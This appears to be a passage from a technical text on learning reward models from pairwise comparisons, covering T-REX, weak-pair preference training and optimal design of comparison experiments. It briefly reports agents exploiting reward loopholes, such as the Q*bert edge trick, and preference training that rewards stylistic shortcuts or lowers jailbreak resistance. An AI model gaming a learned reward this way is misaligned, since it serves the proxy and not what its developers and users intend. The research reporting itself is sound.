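Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) had already tried the idea on Atari games with T-REX, the method they describe in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The work is dated, since it used small networks and simple tasks, but it includes a relevant check. The researchers compared the learned reward with true game scores on play much better than any in the training data.

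For each of eight games, the researchers recorded 12 complete playthroughs by an agent at different points early in its training and ranked them by true score. They then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of play. For most games, they trained it on 6,000 pairs of short clips with the on-screen score hidden. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

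| Game | Best demonstration | New agent | Did the learned reward track better play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | yes |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | yes |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | poorly |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | poorly |

The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but the scores come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate how well the method usually does. The last column is better evidence about the reward model. In Q*bert, the agent scored very high even though the learned reward was poor at ranking good play. The agent had found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, of luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games that neither side clearly won.

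T-REX outperformed the demonstrations on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, at every level of demonstration quality. On a third, Ant, the learned reward tracked true performance less closely, and the robot did worse than the demonstrator in one of two settings.

Ranking errors did little damage. On Hopper, the method still worked with up to about 15% of pairs misordered. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to judge pairs of Atari videos, with six votes per pair. The majority was right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

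Brown and colleagues' second method, D-REX, needs no human judge. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, makes that policy take random actions increasingly often, and assumes that more randomness means worse play. The resulting ranked examples are all about as good as the demonstrations or worse, but agents trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole.

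Since bad players tend to die early, the learned reward might have been just a bonus for staying alive. To test this, the researchers trained other agents on a constant reward of 1 per step. These agents did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

### Weak pairs for language models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, brought the idea to language models. Their hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model that already writes better answers than either. They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats

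$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward of answer $y$ to request $x$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ is a constant. It then minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. An answer's reward is high if training has made the policy more likely to write it.

The first test used UltraFeedback without the answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the remaining answers, and its scores on eight benchmarks were averaged. The second test used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers and those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

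| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 63.9 |
| imitate the preferred weak answers | 56.1 |
| prefer weak answers to weaker ones | 64.5 |
| imitate its own answers | 62.7 |
| prefer its own answers to the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| prefer the 3B model's answers to its own | 63.2 |

Training the model to imitate the weak answers lowered its score by 7.8 points, but training it to prefer those same answers over worse ones raised it by 0.6. This small gain was uneven, as instruction following improved by 2.9 points and coding fell by 1.2. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the score, so the gain didn't come from DPO training as such.

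Geng and colleagues ran a larger test using Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe whose preference data include answers from models with 70 billion parameters and ratings by GPT-4o. They kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the preferred answers with those of Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones with those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge to compare them. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on the original data raised it to 63.0.

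The preferred answers were better than the starting model's on some problems. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote them, had about the same average as the starting model, 57.5, but scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems where the starting model scored 31.2. The pairs made from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B show more clearly that a model can improve by training on answers weaker than its own. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 1.5B model scored 66.2 and the starting model 76.0. After training on these pairs, the starting model scored 79.8.

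Labeling the larger model's answer as better agreed with GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9. Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings made the model worse, and in both, the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from a 32B or 14B model. During this training, the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell, and the researchers suspect the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

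The safety results show how a comparison can favor the worse answer. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the average score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so training on a preference for its answers may have taught the model to give in. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered the average, to 79.1, so the training prompts may be partly responsible.

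### Replications and a critique

Other groups soon used the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a model that got worse when it was trained further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning. Its developers paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and preference training on these pairs improved the model. This supports the value of contrast, but not the value of weak answers, because the preferred answers came from a strong model.

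Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, used only comparisons between outputs of models weaker than the one they were training. Comparisons from three pairs of weaker models raised Qwen3 8B's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. The labels favored the larger model's answer, and the researchers checked them against known answers. In most comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. Where only one was right, the larger model had written it in about two thirds of the reasoning comparisons, so training helped even though roughly a third of the checkable labels were wrong. However, comparisons between two ZeroSearch search agents of different sizes lowered the score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points.

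*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain. The team first replicated the main finding on a reasoning model: pairs from two weak models worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers, while imitating the weak model's preferred answers made the model worse. They then paired one model's solutions to 3,500 problems in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But if reversed labels also help, part of the gain may have nothing to do with which answer is better. This is hard to reconcile with the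 result from Geng and colleagues, whose reversed pairs lowered the score.

The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They compared answer pairs from two fixed models with a dataset in which many models wrote the answers and a language model judged them. Training the small model OLMo 2 1B on the judged data raised its average score by 4.8 points, while training it on the fixed-model pairs lowered the score by 0.1. The fixed-model pairs also did worse than the judged data on models from other families.

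Their explanation is that two models differ in habits as well as in quality. Suppose the better model uses some stylistic feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the worse model in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who guesses the label from this feature alone, and flips a coin when it doesn't separate the answers, will be right with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the better of two models uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the worse one in 30%, bullet points alone predict 80% of the preference labels. Collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't change this figure. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting features, such as bold type and heading marks, in answers to mathematics problems. For one pair of models, it separated preferred from rejected answers perfectly.

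The policy fit the labels much better when trained on fixed pairs than on the judged data, but its benchmark scores did not improve to match. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models trained, but left it well below the average with judged data. Several of the nine models were larger than the ones being trained, so this tests the two-model recipe more than it tests weak answers. The evidence about style is also correlational, because the researchers didn't remove the stylistic habits and retrain. Still, a reward model trained on such pairs could learn the same shortcut, and might score a bad answer above a good one because it has bullet points.

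### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where the task is to sort random points into two classes. The correct rule has a parameter vector $\theta^*$, and a model is more accurate the smaller the angle between its own vector and $\theta^*$. Two teachers, a better one $\theta_c$ and a worse one $\theta_r$, label the same points. Training raises the student's probability of giving the better teacher's label and lowers its probability of giving the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

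$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The first and second teachers' angles to $\theta^*$ have cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. The part of $v$ that points toward the correct rule has size $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. In many dimensions, the errors of randomly chosen teachers are nearly at right angles to the student's, so they do little harm at first. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

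The improvement in this example is tiny, though. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With further training, the student's vector turns toward $v$, and accuracy falls toward 57%, below both teachers. Two teachers from the same family may work better, because the subtraction removes the errors they share, though not the tendencies in which they differ.

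The student improves only if training stops in time. The pairs don't show when to stop, so developers find out by testing the model on something else. *Olmo 3* reports that stopping early was important, and its developers used benchmark results to choose the amount of preference data.

### From 3 headings to 81

The simplest experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the lack of a stopping point. They defined an answer's quality as its number of bold section headings and trained Llama 3.2 3B, which used 5.9 headings on average.

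| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 5.9 |
| imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training on the 3-over-2 pairs raised the model's output from 5.9 headings to 81.1, although every preferred answer in those pairs had fewer headings than the model already used. The model turned nearly every word into a heading. The reversed pairs lowered the number and the equal pairs hardly changed it, so the increase came from the order of the labels.

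This is a large success under the experiment's definition, where more headings are always better, but it would be very bad for a reader, and the pairs are consistent with both cases. Suppose the reward of an answer with $n$ headings is $an-bn^2$. The reward difference between 3 headings and 2 is then $a-5b$. This difference is 1 both when $a=1$ and $b=0$, where more headings are always better, and when $a=2$ and $b=0.2$, where the reward peaks at 5 headings. Both rewards therefore predict that 3 headings win 73% of the votes against 2. But the first puts an answer with 81 headings 75 above an answer with 6, while the second puts it more than 1,100 below.

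The span condition applies here too. If we represent an answer by $n$ and $n^2$, the difference vector for 3 against 2 is (1, 5), and the vector for 81 against 6 is (75, 6525), which is not a multiple of the first. The training pairs taught the model which direction to move in, but how far it moved depended on the length of training and on its tendency to continue a trend.

The figure of 81.1 may overstate what the model learned from the preferences, because imitating answers with 9 headings also took the model well past its examples, to 24.6. Perhaps each heading a language model writes makes the next one more likely.

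To learn where adding headings stops helping, the experimenter has to include pairs in which the answer with more headings might lose, such as one with 6 headings against one with 20. Finding that point takes more judgments than estimating a constant effect per heading. The answers can all be weak, as long as some have too many headings and others too few.

All the language-model experiments above trained the policy directly, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. DPO uses the same loss as reward-model training, and a separate reward model would get the same information from the same pairs. But a benchmark measures what the policy writes, and its score can rise even if the policy's implicit reward ranks strong answers badly, as happened with the learned reward in Q*bert. A separate reward model also faces a harder test, because it has to score whatever a policy produces later,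 including an answer made entirely of headings, whereas developers can stop DPO while the policy is still close to where it started. A direct test would train a reward model only on weak pairs and check how it orders much stronger answers, as in the T-REX experiments with recorded games.

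## Measuring how informative a set of comparisons is

In the council example, votes on A against B and on E against F put answer C 2.5 above the best demonstration. That calculation assumed unlimited votes. With a budget of 1,000, the estimate of C's lead will have some error, which depends on how the council divides the votes between the two pairs. If we have a rough idea of the rewards, we can use the information matrix to calculate the size of that error before anyone votes.

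### The information matrix

Take a single vote between two outputs with difference vector $v$. Let $p=\sigma(w\cdot v)$ be the probability that the first output wins, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood of the vote is

$$y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is $(y-p)\,v$, and its second derivative is $-p(1-p)\,vv^\top$, where $vv^\top$ is the matrix whose $(i,j)$ entry is $v_i v_j$. The second derivative measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. If it curves sharply, a small change in the weights makes the votes much less probable, so the votes determine the weights precisely.

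Reversing the sign and adding up all the votes, with $n_k$ votes on pair $k$, gives the information matrix:

$$M=\sum_k n_k\,p_k(1-p_k)\,v_kv_k^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the outputs are equally good, 0.20 when one leads by 1 and 0.045 when one leads by 3, so votes with a predictable result add little information. The information about a direction $u$ in the space of weights is $u^\top Mu$, the sum of $n_k\,p_k(1-p_k)(u\cdot v_k)^2$ over the pairs. It is zero if $u$ is orthogonal to the difference vector of every compared pair, as happened with the weight on proposing a trial.

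The inverse of the matrix describes the error. With many votes, the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights is approximately normally distributed around the true weights, with covariance matrix $M^{-1}$. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, give this as the central reason for maximizing information when choosing a design. The estimate of a target contrast $t$ has variance

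$$t^\top M^{-1}t.$$

If some directions are missing, $M$ has no ordinary inverse, but a generalized inverse gives the correct variance for every contrast that meets the span condition.

C's lead over A is twice the reward difference between A and B, minus the difference between E and F. With $n_1$ votes on the first pair and $n_2$ on the second, its variance is

$$\frac{4}{0.197\,n_1}+\frac{1}{0.235\,n_2}.$$

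An equal split of 1,000 votes gives a variance of 0.049, or a standard error of 0.22, so the estimate will usually fall between about 2.1 and 2.9. The best split lowers the variance to 0.043 by putting 686 votes on A against B, because any error in that difference counts twice. These figures are approximations for large samples and don't apply if one output of a pair wins every vote.

### Five ways to compare designs

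One design may estimate the weight on correctness precisely and the weight on brevity poorly, while another does the reverse. To choose between them, an experimenter has to reduce each matrix to a single number. Statisticians use five main criteria for this, named with letters unrelated to the council's answers.

| Criterion | Formula | What the best design makes as small as possible |
|---|---|---|
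| D | maximize $\det M$ | the volume of the region of weights that fit the votes |
| A | minimize $\operatorname{tr} M^{-1}$ | the average variance of the estimated weights |
| E | maximize the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ | the variance in the worst direction |
| G | minimize the largest $t^\top M^{-1}t$ over a set of contrasts | the variance of the worst prediction |
| c | minimize $c^\top M^{-1}c$ | the variance of one chosen contrast $c$ |

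Bailey and Cameron (2011) explain in *Using graphs to find the best block designs* that D stands for determinant, A for average and E for extreme.

The criteria can disagree. Suppose one design provides 9 units of information about the weight on correctness and 1 about the weight on brevity, while another provides 4 and 2, and the errors in the two estimated weights are independent in both designs. The first design is better on the D-criterion because its determinant is larger, 9 against 8. The second is better on the A-criterion because its variances add up to 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, compared with 1/9 + 1 = 1.11 for the first. The second is also better on the E-criterion because its weakest direction has 2 units of information instead of 1. But someone who only wants to know the weight on correctness should choose the first.

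Some of these rankings depend on the units. If we measure brevity in tens of words instead of hundreds, every brevity figure becomes ten times as large, and the information about brevity's weight becomes a hundred times as large. The first design then ranks higher on the A- and E-criteria too. The D-criterion ranks the designs as before, because the change multiplies both determinants by the same factor. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (Nyarko, 2019) reports that most work on optimal paired-comparison designs uses the D-criterion.

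### Comparisons as an electrical network

If outputs share no features, each has its own unknown reward. The difference vector for a pair then has a 1 for one output, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. We can again draw outputs as points and compared pairs as lines between them, giving each line the weight $n_k\,p_k(1-p_k)$. The information matrix is the weighted Laplacian of this graph. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the lines that meet at an output, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the line between two outputs. As before, we have to fix one reward, say at zero.

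Laplacians also describe electrical circuits. If we treat each compared pair as a wire with resistance $1/(n_k\,p_k(1-p_k))$, the variance of the estimated difference between any two outputs is the effective resistance between them. Resistances along a single route add up, and each extra route lowers the effective resistance.

Suppose four outputs have nearly equal rewards and we have $n$ votes. A pair with $m$ votes then has resistance $4/m$.

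- On a path, we compare output 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4. Each pair has $n/3$ votes and a resistance of $12/n$, so the difference between outputs 1 and 4 has a variance of $36/n$.
- In a star, we compare output 1 with each of the others. Any two of the outer outputs are two steps apart, so their difference has a variance of $24/n$.
- If we compare all six pairs equally, each has $n/6$ votes and a resistance of $24/n$. The two-step routes through the other outputs halve the resistance between any two outputs to $12/n$.
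- If one pair gets every vote, its difference has a variance of $4/n$. We learn nothing about the other two outputs.

The main criteria also correspond to properties of this graph, which Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) use to choose pairs in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*. The A-criterion minimizes the average resistance between outputs. The E-criterion maximizes the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian. Algebraic connectivity plays the same role as the connectivity defined by Pukdee and colleagues, and it is also zero if the graph is disconnected.

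The determinant in the D-criterion is a sum with one term for each spanning tree, a set of lines that links all the outputs without a loop. Each term is the product of the weights on that tree's lines.

The table shows how many votes several designs need to do as well as comparing all six pairs equally. A ring is a path with an extra comparison between its two ends.

| Design | Pairs | D | A | E | Worst pair |
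|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| path | 3 | 1.26 times | 1.67 times | 3.41 times | 3 times |
| star | 3 | 1.26 times | 1.50 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| ring | 4 | 1.06 times | 1.11 times | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |
| all pairs | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The path and the star do equally well on the D-criterion, because each contains exactly one spanning tree. But the path is clearly worse for comparing distant outputs. The ring removes most of this disadvantage without using more votes.

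### How to tell that a design is optimal

In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a theorem that lets us check whether a design is D-optimal without comparing it with every other design. Kahle and colleagues state a version for paired comparisons. Let $d$ be the number of unknown weights, or one less than the number of outputs if they share no features. A design is D-optimal exactly when every pair that people could compare satisfies

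$$p(1-p)\,v^\top M^{-1}v\;\le\;\frac{d}{n},$$

with equality for the pairs it uses. The left side is the variance of the predicted chance of winning, divided by the variance of a single vote. A D-optimal design also makes the largest value of this quantity as small as possible. It is therefore G-optimal for predictions weighted in this way, and the theorem is known as an equivalence theorem.

For the four nearly equal outputs, the condition requires a variance of at most $12/n$ for every pair. The path fails because its two ends have a variance of $36/n$. Comparing the ends as well turns the path into a ring, which fails because opposite outputs have a variance of $16/n$. Adding the two opposite pairs means all six pairs are compared, and comparing them equally often meets the condition, with a variance of exactly $12/n$ for each pair.

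The theorem assumes that a pair can receive any fraction of the votes, so whole numbers of votes can only approximate the optimum. It also assumes that the rewards are known and that the predictions that matter are about the same pairs people can compare. This last assumption fails for outputs the policy has yet to write.

When rewards differ, the best design can leave pairs out. Suppose three outputs are equally spaced in reward, with neighbors at least 1.06 apart. A D-optimal design never compares the best with the worst, because the result is so predictable that votes on the two neighboring pairs are more useful. If the outputs are closer together, all three pairs get some votes. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) study such small cases in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model* and find that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the rewards.

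Linking $m$ outputs takes at least $m-1$ pairs. *The semialgebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2021, the published version of their 2019 paper) proves that if a D-optimal design uses only $m-1$ pairs, they form a path.

The equivalence theorem explains why. A design with the minimum number of pairs does best on the D-criterion when it divides the votes equally among them. It is then D-optimal only if every pair it leaves out has a value of $1/(p(1-p))$ at least as large as the sum of the values along the route of compared pairs that links its two outputs. Suppose three compared pairs meet at one output, as in a star. At least two of its three partners are both no worse than it or both no better. The gap between those two can't exceed the larger of their gaps to the central output, so leaving out their comparison violates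 this condition. By the same argument, the path must run in order of reward.

When outputs are close in reward, the best design uses more than the minimum number of pairs, so a path isn't optimal.

### Designs for many outputs

The shape of the graph matters more as the number of outputs grows. With 100 nearly equal outputs, a path needs about 34 times as many votes as comparing all pairs equally often to reach the same average variance, and a star needs about twice as many.

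Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove similar results in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* for rewards that need not be equal. They study the minimax error, the error of the best estimation method on the rewards that are hardest for it. The rewards must lie within known limits, because otherwise the worst-case error is unbounded. For $m$ outputs and $n$ votes on pairs chosen in advance, the total squared error is at best of order $m^2/n$. Comparing all pairs achieves this, and so does a star. On a path or a ring, the error is at least of order $m^3/n$.

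An expander, a graph in which each output has few links but no large group of outputs has only a few links to the rest, also achieves the best order of error. Comparing every pair of 1,000 outputs once takes 499,500 votes, while an expander with six comparisons per output takes 3,000. Shah and colleagues recommend such sparse designs when votes are limited.

The barbell design does badly. It compares every pair within each of two groups but only one pair across them. Suppose developers compare ten demonstrations with each other, ten policy outputs with each other, and one policy output with one demonstration. If they divide 1,000 votes equally among these 91 pairs, the pair linking the groups gets 11. Even if the two linked outputs are nearly equal, the estimated reward difference between them has a standard error of about 0.6, and more votes within the groups would not reduce it.

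Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. Shah and colleagues also measure the average squared error on the compared pairs, weighted by each pair's share of the votes. This error is of order $m/n$ for every connected graph. A reward model can therefore predict new votes on the compared pairs well even if it is unreliable about pairs of outputs that are far apart in the graph.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, estimate $e^{r_i}$, the exponential of each reward, assuming a fixed, large number of votes on each pair. They find that the relative error is proportional to the square root of the graph's electrical resistance, up to logarithmic factors. On a path, the error grows with the square root of the number of outputs, but in a star or a two-dimensional grid it hardly grows. Only their upper bound increases with the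 spread of the rewards, so exactly how much a wide spread affects the error remains open.

Osting and colleagues used Yahoo! movie ratings to test how much it helps to choose which pairs to compare. Adding a few well-chosen comparisons significantly increased the information in the ranking, while adding the same number at random had no appreciable effect. They also found that college football schedules would be more informative with more games between conferences. Their method treats each result as a numerical difference with constant noise, so it doesn't account for the loss of information when one side almost always wins.

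The star is attractive in practice because it needs only one reference output. Bailey and Cameron observe that scientists tend to like designs that include one control treatment everywhere, because they were trained to compare everything with a control. Nemotron 3.5's chat training is also a star, with a single fixed response as the reference.

But the star's good results depend on the Bradley–Terry model. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers weaker assumptions, under which a connected graph may not be enough even with unlimited votes. The estimate can fail when no two outputs in a large group are compared with each other, as with the outer outputs of a star. If we assume only that the better output in a pair wins more than half the votes, we can't tell which of two outputs that both beat the reference is better.

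### Outputs described by attributes

Researchers in marketing and health economics often describe options by their attributes and ask people to choose between two options. Suppose the options are answers that each have or lack evidence, a summary, a reply to objections and a proposal for a trial. We code each attribute as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. A main effect is the effect of one attribute on its own. A two-way interaction arises if, for example, evidence adds more to an answer that also has a summary.

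The best pairs depend on which effects we want to estimate. The figures below come from Nyarko's formulas and are averages over all pairs with the stated number of differences. They omit the factor $p(1-p)$.

| Attributes that differ | Information per vote on each main effect | Information per vote on each two-way interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

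To estimate main effects, the two answers in a pair should differ in every attribute. A single vote can't show which attribute made the difference, but a design can separate the effects by using many such pairs with different combinations of attributes. For example, comparing an answer that has evidence and a summary with one that has a reply to objections and a trial helps estimate all four effects at once.

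The same pairs give no information about two-way interactions. An interaction enters the reward through the product of two attribute codes. If both codes change sign, the product stays the same and cancels out of the difference vector. Pairs that differ in half the attributes are best for estimating these effects. In a companion paper, *Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* (2019), Nyarko shows that the best number of differing attributes also depends on how many levels each attribute has. With four attributes, the best number is two when each attribute has two or three levels, and three when each has four or more.

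No design is best for all these effects at once, so Nyarko uses the D-criterion as a compromise. Experimenters often vary only some attributes in each pair, because people find it hard to weigh options that differ in many ways. If only two of the four attributes can vary, the information about each main effect falls from 4 to 2.

These designs also assume, unrealistically, that every weight is zero, which would make each vote a coin toss. Großmann, Holling and colleagues note in *A Comparison of Efficient Designs for Choices Between Two Options* that researchers often derive optimal designs this way. Suppose instead that each of the four attributes has a weight of 0.5. An answer with all of them scores 4 higher than an answer with none and wins 98% of the time, so a vote provides only about a fourteenth of the information it would if the weights were zero. A pair with two attributes on each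 side is still evenly matched and loses no information.

### The best design depends on the unknown rewards

The information matrix contains $p$, which depends on the rewards the experiment is meant to measure. We would therefore need to know those rewards to choose the best comparisons for measuring them.

One approach is to guess the rewards and choose the best design for that guess, called a locally optimal design. Kahle and colleagues credit this approach to Herman Chernoff's 1953 work. It works well if the guess is close, for example because an existing reward model already gives rough scores, but the design may leave out informative pairs if the guess is wrong.

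A Bayesian design averages over many possible rewards. For the D-criterion, it maximizes

$$\int \log\det M(\xi,w)\,\pi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\xi$ is the design and $\pi(w)$ is the prior probability density of the weights $w$. This lets an experimenter use what is already known without relying on a single guess. *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* applies the idea to tournament schedules, where past results provide information about the players before the first match. The design still depends on the prior, which is likely to be least reliable for outputs unlike any that people have judged.

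A maximin design protects against the worst case. We first define a design's efficiency at given rewards as

$$\left(\frac{\det M(\xi,w)}{\det M(\xi^*_w,w)}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $\xi^*_w$ is the best design for those rewards. An efficiency of one half means that the design needs twice as many votes as the best one. A maximin design has the highest possible efficiency at the rewards that suit it least. Graßhoff and Schwabe propose such designs because they perform well for all rewards.

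For outputs without shared features, comparing all pairs equally often is a maximin design by symmetry. With four outputs, Kahle and colleagues find that this design can need up to twice as many votes as the best design when the rewards are so far apart that only neighboring outputs are worth comparing. The best design then gives each of the three neighboring pairs a third of the votes, while the equal design gives each a sixth. The equal design needs about 15% more votes when the rewards are spaced 1 apart, and about 86% more when they are spaced 3 apart. For $m$ outputs, it can need up to $m/2$ times as many votes as the best design.

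Röttger and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations. As the rewards spread out, the equal design becomes less efficient on average, and the D-optimal design uses fewer pairs. But in both real datasets they examined, the original researchers' design was less efficient than comparing all possible choice sets equally. Equal comparison is therefore a reasonable starting point when the outputs are few and similar. Another option is to collect some votes first and use them to choose the remaining pairs.

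### Precision in directions that don't matter

Even when the rewards are known, D-optimality may be the wrong criterion because it gives no direction priority over any other. Rescaling a feature therefore doesn't change the ranking of designs. Halving the error in an irrelevant weight improves a design's score as much as halving the error in the weight that decides whether a new output beats the best demonstration.

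The equivalence theorem shows how many extra votes this can require. When rewards are nearly equal, the estimated reward difference for each pair used in a D-optimal design has a variance of $4d/n$. If one of those pairs received all the votes, its variance would be $4/n$. With the 4,096 features of Llama 3.1 8B, a standard error of 0.5 would take 65,536 votes under the D-optimal design, but only 16 if all the votes went to that pair. The A- and E-criteria have a similar fault because they also include errors in directions that may never affect a choice.

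One argument for D-optimality is that a reward model has to judge many outputs, and a policy in training may exploit a direction that a design for a single contrast leaves unmeasured. But the design need not cover all 4,096 directions. If the policy's outputs differ from the best demonstration in only 20 directions, and people can compare outputs that differ in just those, a D-optimal design for the smaller problem has a variance of at most $80/n$, so 320 votes are enough for the same standard error of 0.5. To choose that design, the experimenter needs to know which 20 directions matter, and the existing demonstrations may not show them.

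## Choosing comparisons to judge outputs outside the compared set

An experimenter who knows which contrast matters can choose the comparisons that estimate it most precisely, even if nobody can compare the new output. To do this, the experimenter applies the c-criterion to a contrast that no compared pair measures directly. Statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s for ordinary measurements, where it is easiest to follow.

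### Measuring inside an interval to predict outside it

Suppose we can measure a quantity $f(x)$ at any $x$ between −1 and 1, each time with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. We know that $f$ is a polynomial of a given degree, and we want to estimate $f(2)$ from $n$ measurements. Hoel and Levine solved this problem. *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs* (Broniatowski and Celant, 2018) derives the solution in two steps.

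The first step divides the measurements among a given set of points. Three values determine a quadratic, so if we measure at −1, 0 and 1, we can calculate

$$f(2)=f(-1)-3f(0)+3f(1).$$

Errors at 0 and 1 count three times as much as errors at −1, so the best shares of the measurements are 1/7 at −1 and 3/7 each at 0 and 1. The variance of the prediction is then $(1+3+3)^2\sigma^2/n$, or $49\,\sigma^2/n$. In general, each point's share should be proportional to the absolute value of its coefficient, which makes the variance the square of the sum of those absolute values, times $\sigma^2/n$.

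The second step is to choose the points. For a polynomial of degree $m$, the best ones are the Chebyshev nodes, $\cos(k\pi/m)$ for $k=0,\dots,m$. With these points, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is $T_m(x)^2\,\sigma^2/n$, where $T_m$ is a Chebyshev polynomial. The first three are $T_1(x)=x$, $T_2(x)=2x^2-1$ and $T_3(x)=4x^3-3x$. The table shows the factor $T_m(x)^2$. Using all $n$ measurements on $f(1)$ directly would give a factor of 1.

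| Prediction at | Line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 49 | 676 |
| 3 | 9 | 289 | 9,801 |

Predicting just outside the interval takes few measurements, whatever the degree. Further out, a higher degree takes many more. At $x=2$, we need 169 times as many measurements for a cubic as for a line to get the same precision.

A good design reduces this loss of precision but can't eliminate it. In an example from Hoel and Levine, 52 measurements of a cubic $f$ each have an error with variance 1. The best design for predicting $f(2)$ has 5 measurements at −1, 12 at −½, 20 at ½ and 15 at 1, and the prediction has a variance of 13. With 13 measurements at each of four evenly spaced points, the variance is about 20.

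Broniatowski and Celant also prove that a design by Guest, which minimizes the largest variance inside the interval, is not the best design for predicting outside it. For the quadratic, Guest's design puts a third of the measurements at each of −1, 0 and 1. Its factor at $x=2$ is 57, compared with 49 for the best design. Both designs use the same three points and differ only in how they divide the measurements among them.

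If we don't know exactly where we will need a prediction, we can plan for the most distant point. The variance increases as we move away from the interval, so the best design for a point $c>1$ also minimizes the largest variance between 1 and $c$.

### Elfving's theorem

Outputs usually differ in many features, so we need a version of this result that isn't limited to a single variable $x$. *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory* (Elfving, 1952) gives one for measurements that depend on two unknown coefficients. To estimate one weighted sum of the coefficients, the best allocation needs only two kinds of measurement, however many are available.

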